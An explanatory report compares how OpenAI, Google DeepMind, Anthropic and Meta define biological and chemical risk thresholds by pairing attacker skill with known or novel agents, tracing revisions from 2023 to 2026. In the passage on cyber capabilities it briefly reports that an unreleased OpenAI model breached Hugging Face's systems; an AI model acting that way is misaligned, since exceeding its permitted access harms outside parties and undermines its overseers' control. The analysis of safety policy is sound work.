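# How AI safety frameworks pair an attacker's skill with known or novel threat agents

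## What does OpenAI's framework say about who makes which threat?

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, describe these frameworks as a type of voluntary self-governance. The company writes the rules, applies them to its own models and may revise them. California and the European Union have since made some of this compulsory, and OpenAI responded to their laws with its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

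The Preparedness Framework is the older and more important of OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, of December 2023, graded each risk on four levels, from Low to Critical. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, keeps only the top two, High and Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI was still rating new models High or Critical in November.

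High and Critical are capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that oblige the developer to act once a model has them. OpenAI defines each threshold as something a model could help someone do, or could do alone, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). Only the biological and chemical thresholds distinguish between the people a model might help according to their skill.

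In those thresholds, an agent is the organism, toxin or chemical that does the harm; software that carries out tasks on its own is always called an "AI agent" here. A known agent is one that somebody has already described, listed or used. A novel agent is new in some respect, and people disagree about which respect counts. An actor tier is the skill level a framework assumes in the person the model helps. Uplift is how much more that person can do with the model than with other available tools.

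OpenAI's framework considers who the attacker is even before it applies its thresholds. OpenAI tracks an area only if the risk there meets five criteria, including that it be "net new". This means that the outcome could not be achieved at that scale, at that cost or "by that threat actor" without frontier AI, using tools from about 2021. An old weapon can therefore count as a new risk if people who could not make it before become able to. The High threshold depends on this idea.

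### High: a novice and a known threat

OpenAI defines its two levels in general terms before applying them to any field. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical capabilities carry a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector" that has "no ready precedent". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, says that High capabilities amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capabilities introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not define "vector" or "pathway", though both seem to mean a way the harm could happen. The general definitions distinguish the levels only by novelty, and the framework mentions skill only in the row for biology and chemistry.

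In that row, a model reaches High if it can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

"Can" refers to what the model is able to do, even if it would refuse to do it for a member of the public, so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still be at High. OpenAI approximates what a determined attacker could extract by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available.

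"Counterfactual assistance" means uplift. It compares what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Because the year is fixed, the baseline does not rise as chatbots improve, so a new model that is only as helpful as last year's can still show a large uplift. The row gives no number for "meaningful", such as how much more often a novice would have to succeed.

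OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Such a person lacks specialist knowledge, but the definition is still narrower than the everyday meaning of the word, which would include people with no scientific training.

To meet OpenAI's High threshold, a model must help a novice "create" a "known" threat. OpenAI does not define "known"; in describing the resulting harm, it adds only that these are "known reference-class threats". The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the High wording almost unchanged, as the second of three tiers, and adds some examples of the help. In these, the model helps the novice troubleshoot successfully and gives detailed, accurate information of the sort a subject-matter expert might provide, which a non-specialist would have trouble finding on the open internet or in manuals.

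### Critical: an expert and a novel threat, or no person at all

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector".

OpenAI does not define "expert". The word most naturally means a person with advanced training in the relevant field, but the framework does not specify whether this requires a doctorate, years of laboratory work or experience with the particular class of agent. This half of the threshold also does not mention the 2021 baseline. "Enable" still implies some comparison, since a model can hardly enable an expert to do something they could have done anyway.

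"Highly dangerous" adds a condition of severity that the High wording lacks, so a new agent that did little harm would not qualify. OpenAI's example is something comparable to "a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ranks potential bioterrorism agents by priority, and "Class A" is OpenAI's name for the top group. OpenAI describes the severity it means as high mortality and ease of transmission.

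"Threat vector" may be broader than "agent", since a new way of causing severe harm with a known agent could arguably count as a novel vector. The examples for the matching tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* suggest this broader reading because they include the discovery of novel "pathways" as well as novel agents, but they do not define the term.

A model also reaches the Critical threshold if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a "regulated or novel biological threat" with no human intervention. This criterion covers only biological threats, whereas the High threshold also covers chemical ones.

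### The harm behind each level

OpenAI describes the expected harm at each threshold, focusing on the frequency of attacks at High and the size of a single event at Critical. At High, the harm is a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terror events by non-state actors, because more people could carry out attacks of a familiar kind. At Critical, the spread of the ability to create a new threat as severe as a Class A agent "could cause millions of deaths" and badly disrupt public life, and society would have few safeguards against it.

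Both levels share a minimum of severe harm, which a footnote defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set this bar high on purpose so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same threshold wording but sets a far lower minimum for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses from one incident.

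In another footnote, OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. It regards biological threats as potentially more severe, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicators for the whole category. A model's rating for "biological and chemical" capability therefore rests mainly on biological evidence.

### What each level obliges OpenAI to do

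OpenAI may still build and sell a model rated High in this category, but it must protect the model with security controls and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI may argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did an unacceptable amount of harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It can combine these arguments, as long as together they cover every plausible known route to the harm.

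At the Critical level, the duty begins earlier, during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard, but it said that none of its models had reached that level and that it expected to update the framework before one did.

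OpenAI may loosen its requirements at either level if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It weighs all the available evidence rather than relying on test scores alone. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the full board can reverse. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even with no direct evidence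 that they had crossed it. A High rating is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that a novice with the model could make a weapon.

OpenAI now usually rates its leading models High in this category. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that the company treated the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for a user, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* gives all three GPT-5.6 models the same rating, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports it for both GPT-6.2 models in November 2026.

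The Critical duty was first tested in cybersecurity, where the instruction to halt development is nearly identical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned training run still on hold. The company attributed this slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a separate incident in which another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. By 1 September, according to *Path to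 Astra*, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and was preparing the model for release with stronger safeguards. In practice, OpenAI has treated "halt" as a pause on work that does not meet the new controls. It might read the word more strictly for a biological threat, but no such case has tested this.

### Four combinations, two levels

Two actor tiers and two kinds of agent form a two-by-two table of possible combinations, which the wording of the biological and chemical row fills as follows.

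| Person whom the model helps | Known agent | Novel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | High | No level |
| Expert | No level | Critical, if highly dangerous |

OpenAI's High level pairs novices with known threats, and its Critical level pairs experts with novel ones. The wording doesn't cover a model that helps a novice with a novel agent or an expert with a known one, although the *Frontier Governance Framework* does put "minor uplift" to experts in its lowest tier.

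The automation half of the Critical threshold does not fit in the table. The rows are based on the human actor's skill, but here the model does the work, and OpenAI specifies no skill level for anyone who may connect the equipment and give the order. The columns separate known threats from novel ones, but this half covers both, since the threat may be "regulated or novel" and regulated agents are ones that governments have already identified and listed. A model that could produce a regulated agent entirely by itself would be at Critical, even though the agent was already known. OpenAI's general definition of Critical refers to a new vector with no ready precedent, so if this case is to fit, the new element has to be the absence of people from the work.

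## Where did the pairing come from, and what was dropped in 2025?

AI could let more people carry out biological attacks that only a few can carry out now, and it could make the worst possible attack more harmful. OpenAI's High level is mainly about wider access, and its Critical level is mainly about worse harm. Jonas Sandbrink made this distinction in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), six months before OpenAI published its first framework.

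### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink, a researcher at the University of Oxford, linked each danger to a different kind of tool. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge accessible to people without specialist training. Biological design tools learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins, and perhaps eventually whole organisms. Sandbrink expected these tools to raise the "ceiling" of harm, possibly by enabling the creation of pathogens much worse than any found in nature.

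The argument about barriers drew on the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology, yet he may have misunderstood a basic fact about one agent, and his laboratory work on another failed although he had the relevant protocols. Sandbrink thought an AI assistant might have helped him with both. Part of what he lacked was tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers rarely write down. Some of it is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, and AI advice may do little to teach that. An assistant could more easily supply the unwritten adjustments that people can put into words, or combine knowledge from several specialties. The case is an awkward example for a focus on novices, though, because a virologist working on known agents is an expert by most standards.

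In 2023, design tools seemed useful mainly to experts because, even with AI, designing an optimized pathogen would take significant skill, time and resources. It was therefore natural to pair novices with known threats and experts with novel ones. But Sandbrink also drew a grid of what might happen with language models, design tools, both or neither. In the box with both, the maximum possible harm is greater and more people can cause it. That box corresponds to a novice with a novel agent, a combination that has no level in OpenAI's current framework. Sandbrink suggested that language models could make this combination possible by letting people use design tools in plain language, or eventually by becoming better at design than the specialized tools. At the time, he called the risks largely speculative.

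By 2026, AI agents were making the two kinds of tool harder to separate. In April, *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) argued that AI agents can now operate specialized biological models, which helps less experienced users and lets experts try far more designs. In June, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reported that the seven AI agents tested could carry out initial work with such tools. In September, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark, concluded that leading language models can lower barriers to protein design by finding information, identifying tools and using them directly. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, lists wider access and a higher ceiling among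 the risks of combining the two technologies. It adds that non-experts may use AI agents to assemble or adapt new biological tools for narrow tasks.

This evidence is stronger on access to tools than on the creation of novel agents. Lee and colleagues tested whether AI agents could select and operate tools, and recommended separate tests of design ability. There are also practical limits. Researchers told the security nonprofit NTI (2026), which surveyed the field that spring, that model safeguards often block legitimate work, and some experts had noticed a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools. Wider access and a higher ceiling of harm are still different harms, but they can no longer be assigned to separate kinds of tools. OpenAI had already departed from Sandbrink's division in 2023, when it wrote thresholds for novel threats into a framework for its general-purpose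 models.

### The four levels of December 2023

OpenAI's beta framework put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in one category. A model was at the Low level if its information was about as useful as textbooks and search engines for creating these threats.

A model reached Medium if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat. OpenAI acknowledged that this would make such threats more accessible but considered the risk limited because experts already had "significant domain expertise and reputation". It presumably mentioned reputation because experts have careers to lose.

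A model could reach High in two ways. The first was by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat vector, even one that was not especially dangerous. OpenAI called weak novel threats a "leading indicator" of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defenses would be much weaker or might not exist. The second was by enabling anyone with basic training in a relevant field (OpenAI's example was an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI wrote that this would be a major increase in access and would require "drastic action", especially for biological and chemical threats, whose materials are less demanding.

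The condition for people with basic training did not include the word "known", so read literally, it also covered a student who made a novel threat. OpenAI may not have intended this, because it used the word loosely elsewhere. It limited one of the Critical conditions to known threats but left out "known" when explaining why that condition mattered.

Three conditions led to Critical:

- The model enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector.
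- It gave meaningfully better help that enabled anyone, with or without training, to create a known threat.
- It could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel CBRN threat without human intervention.

Apart from automation, these conditions formed two scales, both starting at Medium for an expert making a known threat. On the first scale, the threat stayed known and the level rose as the person needed less skill, to High for someone with basic training and Critical for anyone. On the second, the person stayed an expert and the level rose to High for any novel threat vector and Critical for a highly dangerous one. The beta therefore showed how much OpenAI thought skill and novelty each mattered separately.

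### What changed in April 2025

Version 2 keeps the High level from the skill scale and the Critical level from the novelty scale. Because it drops the starting point the two scales shared, the current levels differ in both the attacker's skill and the novelty of the threat.

| What the model makes possible | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information no more useful than textbooks or search engines | Low | No level | Removed |
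| An expert makes a known threat | Medium | No level | Removed |
| An expert develops a novel threat that is not highly dangerous | High | No level | Removed |
| A person with basic training makes a known threat | High | High | Kept and reworded |
| A person with basic training makes a novel threat | High, read literally | No level | Removed by adding "known" |
| Anyone at all makes a known threat | Critical | High, by implication | Moved down and merged |
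| An expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical | Kept |
| The model completes the whole cycle without people | Critical for any CBRN threat | Critical for biological threats | Narrowed |

The change for "anyone at all" has the largest practical effect. Under the beta, OpenAI could not continue developing a model that could guide a person with no training unless safeguards brought its risk below Critical. Under version 2, such a model would still count as High, because it could presumably also guide someone with a basic technical background. Only the lighter High duties apply, so development can continue.

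OpenAI also stopped treating a weak novel threat as a warning sign. It still promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision, but this early warning depends on the company's forecasts. The beta instead named an observable ability that would have been enough to put a model at High.

Two other changes narrow the category. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also limited the automation condition to biology, so a model that could make a chemical weapon without human help no longer meets the Critical threshold as written.

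One revision works in the opposite direction. In the beta, OpenAI required "meaningfully improved assistance" at High without specifying a baseline. Version 2 added the fixed 2021 baseline, which makes High easier to reach as models improve.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

In the change log at the end of version 2, OpenAI says it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. In its announcement, OpenAI described the change as streamlining the levels into two thresholds tied to specific commitments.

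Medium had one function in the beta, which was to set the highest risk a model could have after safeguards and still be released. OpenAI could therefore already release a model that scored High before safeguards, if they lowered its risk to Medium or below. Fortune (2025) still reported the new policy as a reversal, because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models.

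OpenAI changed how it would show that the safeguards worked. Under the beta, it would rerun the capability tests on the protected model and look for a lower score. In the change log, OpenAI calls this approach "flawed" and replaces it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. The new method is better in principle, because a model that refuses test questions may score low and still help a user who finds a way around the refusals. Once OpenAI stopped using the lower score as proof, it no longer needed Medium as a pass mark.

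Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, regrets the loss of the lower levels anyway. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he concedes that any model OpenAI would build is at least Low, that any decent one is by now at least Medium, and that everyone had agreed Medium models could be released. But he thinks the lower levels were still useful for comparing models. He had used them to make a numerical scale, on which he tentatively put GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, at about 1.7 out of 4 for CBRN. They also let outsiders ask how dangerous a Medium model was and what might change that. With only two thresholds, every model below High gets the same description, whether it is barely more useful than a search engine or almost able to help a novice make a weapon.

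OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for Low and Medium, but it doesn't account for the conditions removed from the upper levels of the biological row. A model could previously reach High by enabling a weak novel threat, or Critical by enabling anyone to create a known one. Both levels carried duties, so these conditions had practical consequences that Medium's did not. The change log mentions neither removal, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the log is incomplete and shouldn't be relied on.

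The missing cases may have been dropped because version 2's general definitions separate the levels by novelty alone. A known threat is an existing route to harm, so it fits High no matter how many people can make it. A weak novel threat fits neither definition well, because it is new but may fall short of OpenAI's minimum for severe harm. If this was OpenAI's reasoning, the company changed the conditions to match a cleaner general scheme and may not have decided that the dropped cases had become less dangerous.

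Despite his other criticisms, Mowshowitz welcomed the new biological and chemical thresholds, writing that OpenAI had strengthened them and that the definitions made more sense. The definitions are clearer, and the 2021 comparison does make High stricter. But most of the other changes in the row either remove a condition or attach a lighter duty to it, so "strengthened" is hard to defend for the whole row. Mowshowitz was more critical of the release rules, which he called "a rather large retreat on the commitments", though he concluded that the change had little practical effect because both versions relied on safeguards to deal with High models.

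### The pairing in the 2026 framework

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 keeps the pairing, with the High wording in Tier 2 and the Critical wording in Tier 3. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but the company has since begun rewriting it.

Sandbrink's distinction is easier to see in this document than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says CBRN risk comes from significantly lower barriers to entry for malicious actors or from significantly greater potential impact, which correspond to wider access and a higher ceiling of harm. It presents these as alternatives and ties neither to a level of skill, since skill levels appear only in the tiers.

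Tier 1 also brings back a lower level, 13 months after OpenAI removed Low and Medium from the Preparedness Framework. It combines the old Low level, for models that offer minimal advantage over public information, with part of the old Medium level, for models that help experts. This help can be fairly substantial. OpenAI's examples include troubleshooting common failures without being asked and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, as well as general information that only an expert could use.

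Tier 1 only partly restores expert help. In the beta, Medium applied to "meaningfully improved" help with a known threat. Tier 1 applies to a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", and doesn't specify whether the threat is known or novel. If "minor" modifies the whole phrase, a model that gives an expert major help with a known agent still falls outside the tiers. If it modifies only "uplift", even a model that greatly lowers barriers to experts would belong in the lowest tier.

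## Do other developers pair skill with novelty in the same way?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all used both the attacker's skill and the novelty of the threat in their frameworks. Google DeepMind once had almost the same pair of levels as OpenAI, then merged them into one that doesn't depend on novelty. Anthropic still has a pair, but it rewrote the part about novel threats twice in 2026. Meta judges the size of the harm separately from the novelty of the weapon.

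### A close match that Google DeepMind dropped

Google DeepMind published its first framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, in May 2024, five months after OpenAI's beta. It had two levels for biological threats. A model reached the amateur level if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat. It reached the expert level if it could significantly help an expert develop a novel threat that might lead to a very severe incident. Google DeepMind defined an expert as someone with a doctorate or more, while OpenAI did not define the term. Google DeepMind also called all its capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", rather than using "critical" only for the more severe one as OpenAI does.

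This pair of levels lasted less than nine months. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced both with a single level for CBRN weapons. A model reached that level if it substantially raised the ability of an actor with few resources to cause mass casualties. That September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) extended the level to actors with low to medium resources. Neither version distinguishes known threats from novel ones. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still includes CBRN as one of three kinds of misuse risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

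When Google DeepMind (2024) launched its framework, it said it would keep revising the framework as its understanding of each risk improved. That general promise doesn't explain why it dropped novelty in particular. One possible reason is that a mass-casualty test makes novelty redundant, because an attack that would kill enough people counts whether or not the agent is already known.

After the merger, a model that helped a poorly resourced amateur make a novel agent could reach Google DeepMind's single level, although OpenAI's framework has no level for that case. But Google DeepMind's framework no longer covered a model that helped only well-funded experts, however new or deadly the result. It had also switched from describing attackers by skill to describing them by resources, and the two don't always go together. A virologist working alone may have great skill and little money, while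 a rich organization may have plenty of money and little skill.

### Help for novices

Developers agree most about a threshold for helping people without specialist training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) described an emerging consensus on one core biological threshold, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies and outside biosafety specialists. The web version calls this threshold "non-expert uplift" and notes that some companies have additional thresholds. The consensus therefore covers the novice side of OpenAI's pairing, and help for experts with novel agents is at most one of the additional thresholds.

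The Forum also compares ways of writing a threshold, which helps explain why companies name a particular kind of person and threat. A company could set a limit on risk itself by estimating how likely a biological attack is and how much harm it would do. This measures what people care about, but the estimates are too uncertain to apply reliably. The company could instead describe a specific outcome, such as AI helping a non-expert create a biological weapon, and judge how much its model would contribute. This ties the model's abilities to a real harm, but scenarios that are both realistic and comprehensive are hard to write.

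Developers find these outcomes through threat modeling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a process that begins with broad kinds of catastrophe and narrows to specific outcomes where AI might help an attacker. A company that works this way ends up with a few scenarios about particular attackers and doesn't need to define a level for every combination of skill and novelty, which may be why some combinations have none.

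Anthropic's version of the novice scenario is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has a threshold titled "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production". A model meets this threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Such a degree usually requires more education than the introductory biology course in OpenAI's 2023 example, but it might include no biology.

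The two thresholds differ in which parts of an attack the model must help with. OpenAI's threshold is whether a novice could create the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it, which is a separate difficulty. But Anthropic also counts a model that helps someone obtain a weapon without making it.

Only the title of Anthropic's threshold limits it to known weapons. The criterion itself does not mention novelty, so on its own, much like OpenAI's beta, it would also cover a novice who made something new. Anthropic's intention is clearer in its February 2026 risk report, which applies the threshold to known weapons and deals separately with weapons deliberately engineered to be more harmful.

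Anthropic's older threshold for novices, CBRN-3, covered all CBRN weapons, whether known or novel. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied it to the same people with basic technical backgrounds. The 2026 policy narrowed the threshold to chemical and biological weapons and added the condition about catastrophic damage. Anthropic explained in the risk report that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more than that of nuclear and radiological ones, for which access to materials is the main obstacle. OpenAI had narrowed its own category in the same way ten months earlier.

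### Who counts as the expert?

Anthropic's threshold for more capable attackers has changed far more. Anthropic added the first version, CBRN-4, in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold depended on who received the help. Designing a novel weapon was only one example of what the help might achieve, so a model could also qualify by greatly speeding up a state's work on known weapons.

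In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set a threshold for "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". The attackers no longer had to be states, and Anthropic gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example. The weapons had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. As in the novice threshold, novelty now appeared only in the title, and the criterion required extreme severity instead.

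Anthropic rewrote this threshold again in version 3.3, dated 26 May 2026, which is still in force. A model now meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs. The model would let this team complete the whole project, from designing the agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic's example is "hundreds") it would otherwise need.

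OpenAI's Critical threshold is therefore about a model that helps an expert, while Anthropic's is about a model that replaces a specialist. A model that let recent PhDs develop a highly dangerous new agent could meet both thresholds, since recent PhDs are experts on most definitions. But a model that helped only world-leading specialists, by making them faster or more inventive, could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's, because it would not have replaced them.

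The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's abilities against what the tools available in 2021 allowed, but gives no baseline date for experts. Anthropic gives no date for novices, but for novel weapons it suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the May revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* that the company now counts only one kind of help and assumes that a lack of top specialists is the only bottleneck that matters. He calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and therefore a weakening of the policy. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* also concludes that the new threshold is harder to pass. Both posts object to Anthropic's description of the change as a clarification in its *System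 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which it published two days after the new policy took effect.

The critics are right that this was a revision, as Anthropic's own changelog for the policy calls it. But the new threshold isn't "strictly harder" to meet, because Anthropic also lowered the required severity. The damage previously had to go far beyond COVID-19, whereas now a weapon with consequences "comparable to or worse than" the pandemic's is enough. A model that could replace a specialist in a project to build such a weapon meets the new threshold but might not have met the old one.

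The new threshold is probably still harder for most models to reach. Under the February wording, a model could qualify by giving a team significant help of any kind, as long as the potential damage was large enough. Now the help must make up for a missing specialist. The AI agents that Righetti and colleagues described, which let experts try far more designs, might greatly help a team that already has its specialist, but that help would not count. If scarce expertise is the main barrier, Anthropic has focused the threshold on the ability that would make the most difference. But if money, time or laboratory work limits such projects just as much, a model could remove one of those obstacles and stay below the threshold.

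Anthropic has applied the two thresholds separately. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, but concluded that the model could not replace the specialists needed to make novel ones. Based on the public evidence, the reviewers thought this conclusion was probably right.

### Anthropic's reasons for the division

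Anthropic's February risk report argues more fully for separating known from novel weapons than either of OpenAI's frameworks does. Anthropic believes that novel weapons are much more difficult to develop, could do more damage, and are harder to reason about because nobody has seen them. It also expects the people who try to develop them to be more sophisticated, such as those in moderately well-resourced weapons programs that some states may run in secret despite international agreements prohibiting them.

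For a novel weapon to cause a catastrophe, someone would have to attempt a well-resourced project, succeed at it, and then use the weapon or lose control of it. Anthropic finds each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still gives the scenario priority because of the severity of the possible damage and the lack of early warning. Terrorists have already used known chemical and biological weapons, though rarely and with limited casualties.

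Anthropic pairs novel weapons with skilled attackers only "for now". Once AI makes it plausible for well-resourced programs to develop such weapons, the company plans to consider whether AI could also help small groups or individuals do so. It already made a rough check in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not give novices enough help to develop novel weapons. OpenAI's current thresholds include no similar plan.

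### Severity as a separate test

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a threat to be both new and "highly dangerous". Meta's 2025 framework separates novelty from severity by listing three chemical and biological outcomes: known weapons of medium impact, high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents, and high-impact weapons with novel capabilities. Deadly known agents therefore have their own category, above less harmful ones.

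In the scenarios used to assess these outcomes, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* covers both state and non-state actors and distinguishes high-skill from low-skill attackers. Meta then judges how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. This test is demanding because a model that made an attack much easier might not be the only way to carry it out.

Meta later made its policy stricter by changing that test. The new test, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, so a model can reach a threshold by providing less help than before. Meta still separates high-skill from low-skill attackers, but only in scenarios "involving human threat actors". This wording leaves room for scenarios in which an AI system acts without a human attacker, similar to the automation half of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

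Anthropic now applies a severity condition at both thresholds. For known weapons it requires only serious potential for catastrophic damage, while for novel ones it uses COVID-19 as the standard. The risk report quotes an estimate that the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths. OpenAI describes a Critical biological threat as one that could cause millions of deaths, so the two companies now consider harms of roughly the same size. They differed more between February and May 2026, when Anthropic considered only damage far beyond the pandemic's.

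### Different duties for novel threats

Similar thresholds can carry very different obligations. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters that block dangerous requests, vetting for users who need exemptions, and security against theft of the model. If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections that are at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most likely threats.

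Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry. It says that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards or steal the model, which would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a company that paused alone might let less careful developers take the lead.

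OpenAI's written commitment to halt development at Critical is firmer, and Anthropic has no equivalent rule for novel weapons. Anthropic's commitments to delay development depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A model could cross the novel-weapons threshold without triggering them, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

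Novel threats are also harder to guard against. A filter for known agents can focus on a limited set of subjects, but research that might lead to a novel agent is much harder to tell apart from ordinary biology. In February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to all the uses that might contribute to a novel weapon, because doing so could hold back beneficial life sciences research. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the downsides for society.

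### A shared threat model or copying?

The table sets out each developer's thresholds. A semicolon separates the lower threshold from the higher one where there are two.

| Document | Skill or resources | Known or novel | Separate severity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novice; expert | Known; novel | "Highly dangerous" for novel threats, above a general minimum |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Non-expert; expert with a doctorate | Known; novel | Severe harm; high-severity incident |
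| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Low to medium resources | No distinction | Severe harm |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Basic technical background; moderately resourced state program | No distinction; novel design as one example | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Basic technical background; threat actors such as expert-backed teams | Non-novel; novel | Catastrophic; far beyond COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Basic technical background; well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Non-novel; novel | Catastrophic; comparable to or worse than COVID-19 |
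| Meta, 2025 | High-skill and low-skill attackers, by scenario | Known and novel | Medium or high impact |

The resemblances are weak evidence that the pairing is correct, because the companies did not reach it independently. Sandbrink had published the distinction between wider access and worse harm before OpenAI's beta appeared. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Anyone writing a framework then had very few examples to follow. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that the wider discussion of such frameworks informed its own, and companies also compare their thinking through the Frontier Model Forum.

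The frameworks most likely resemble one another because a small group of companies consulted many of the same specialists and read one another's documents. Copying alone cannot explain the similarity, since Anthropic gives its own reasons for separating known from novel weapons. If those specialists were wrong about novices or novel agents, most of the frameworks would share the mistake.

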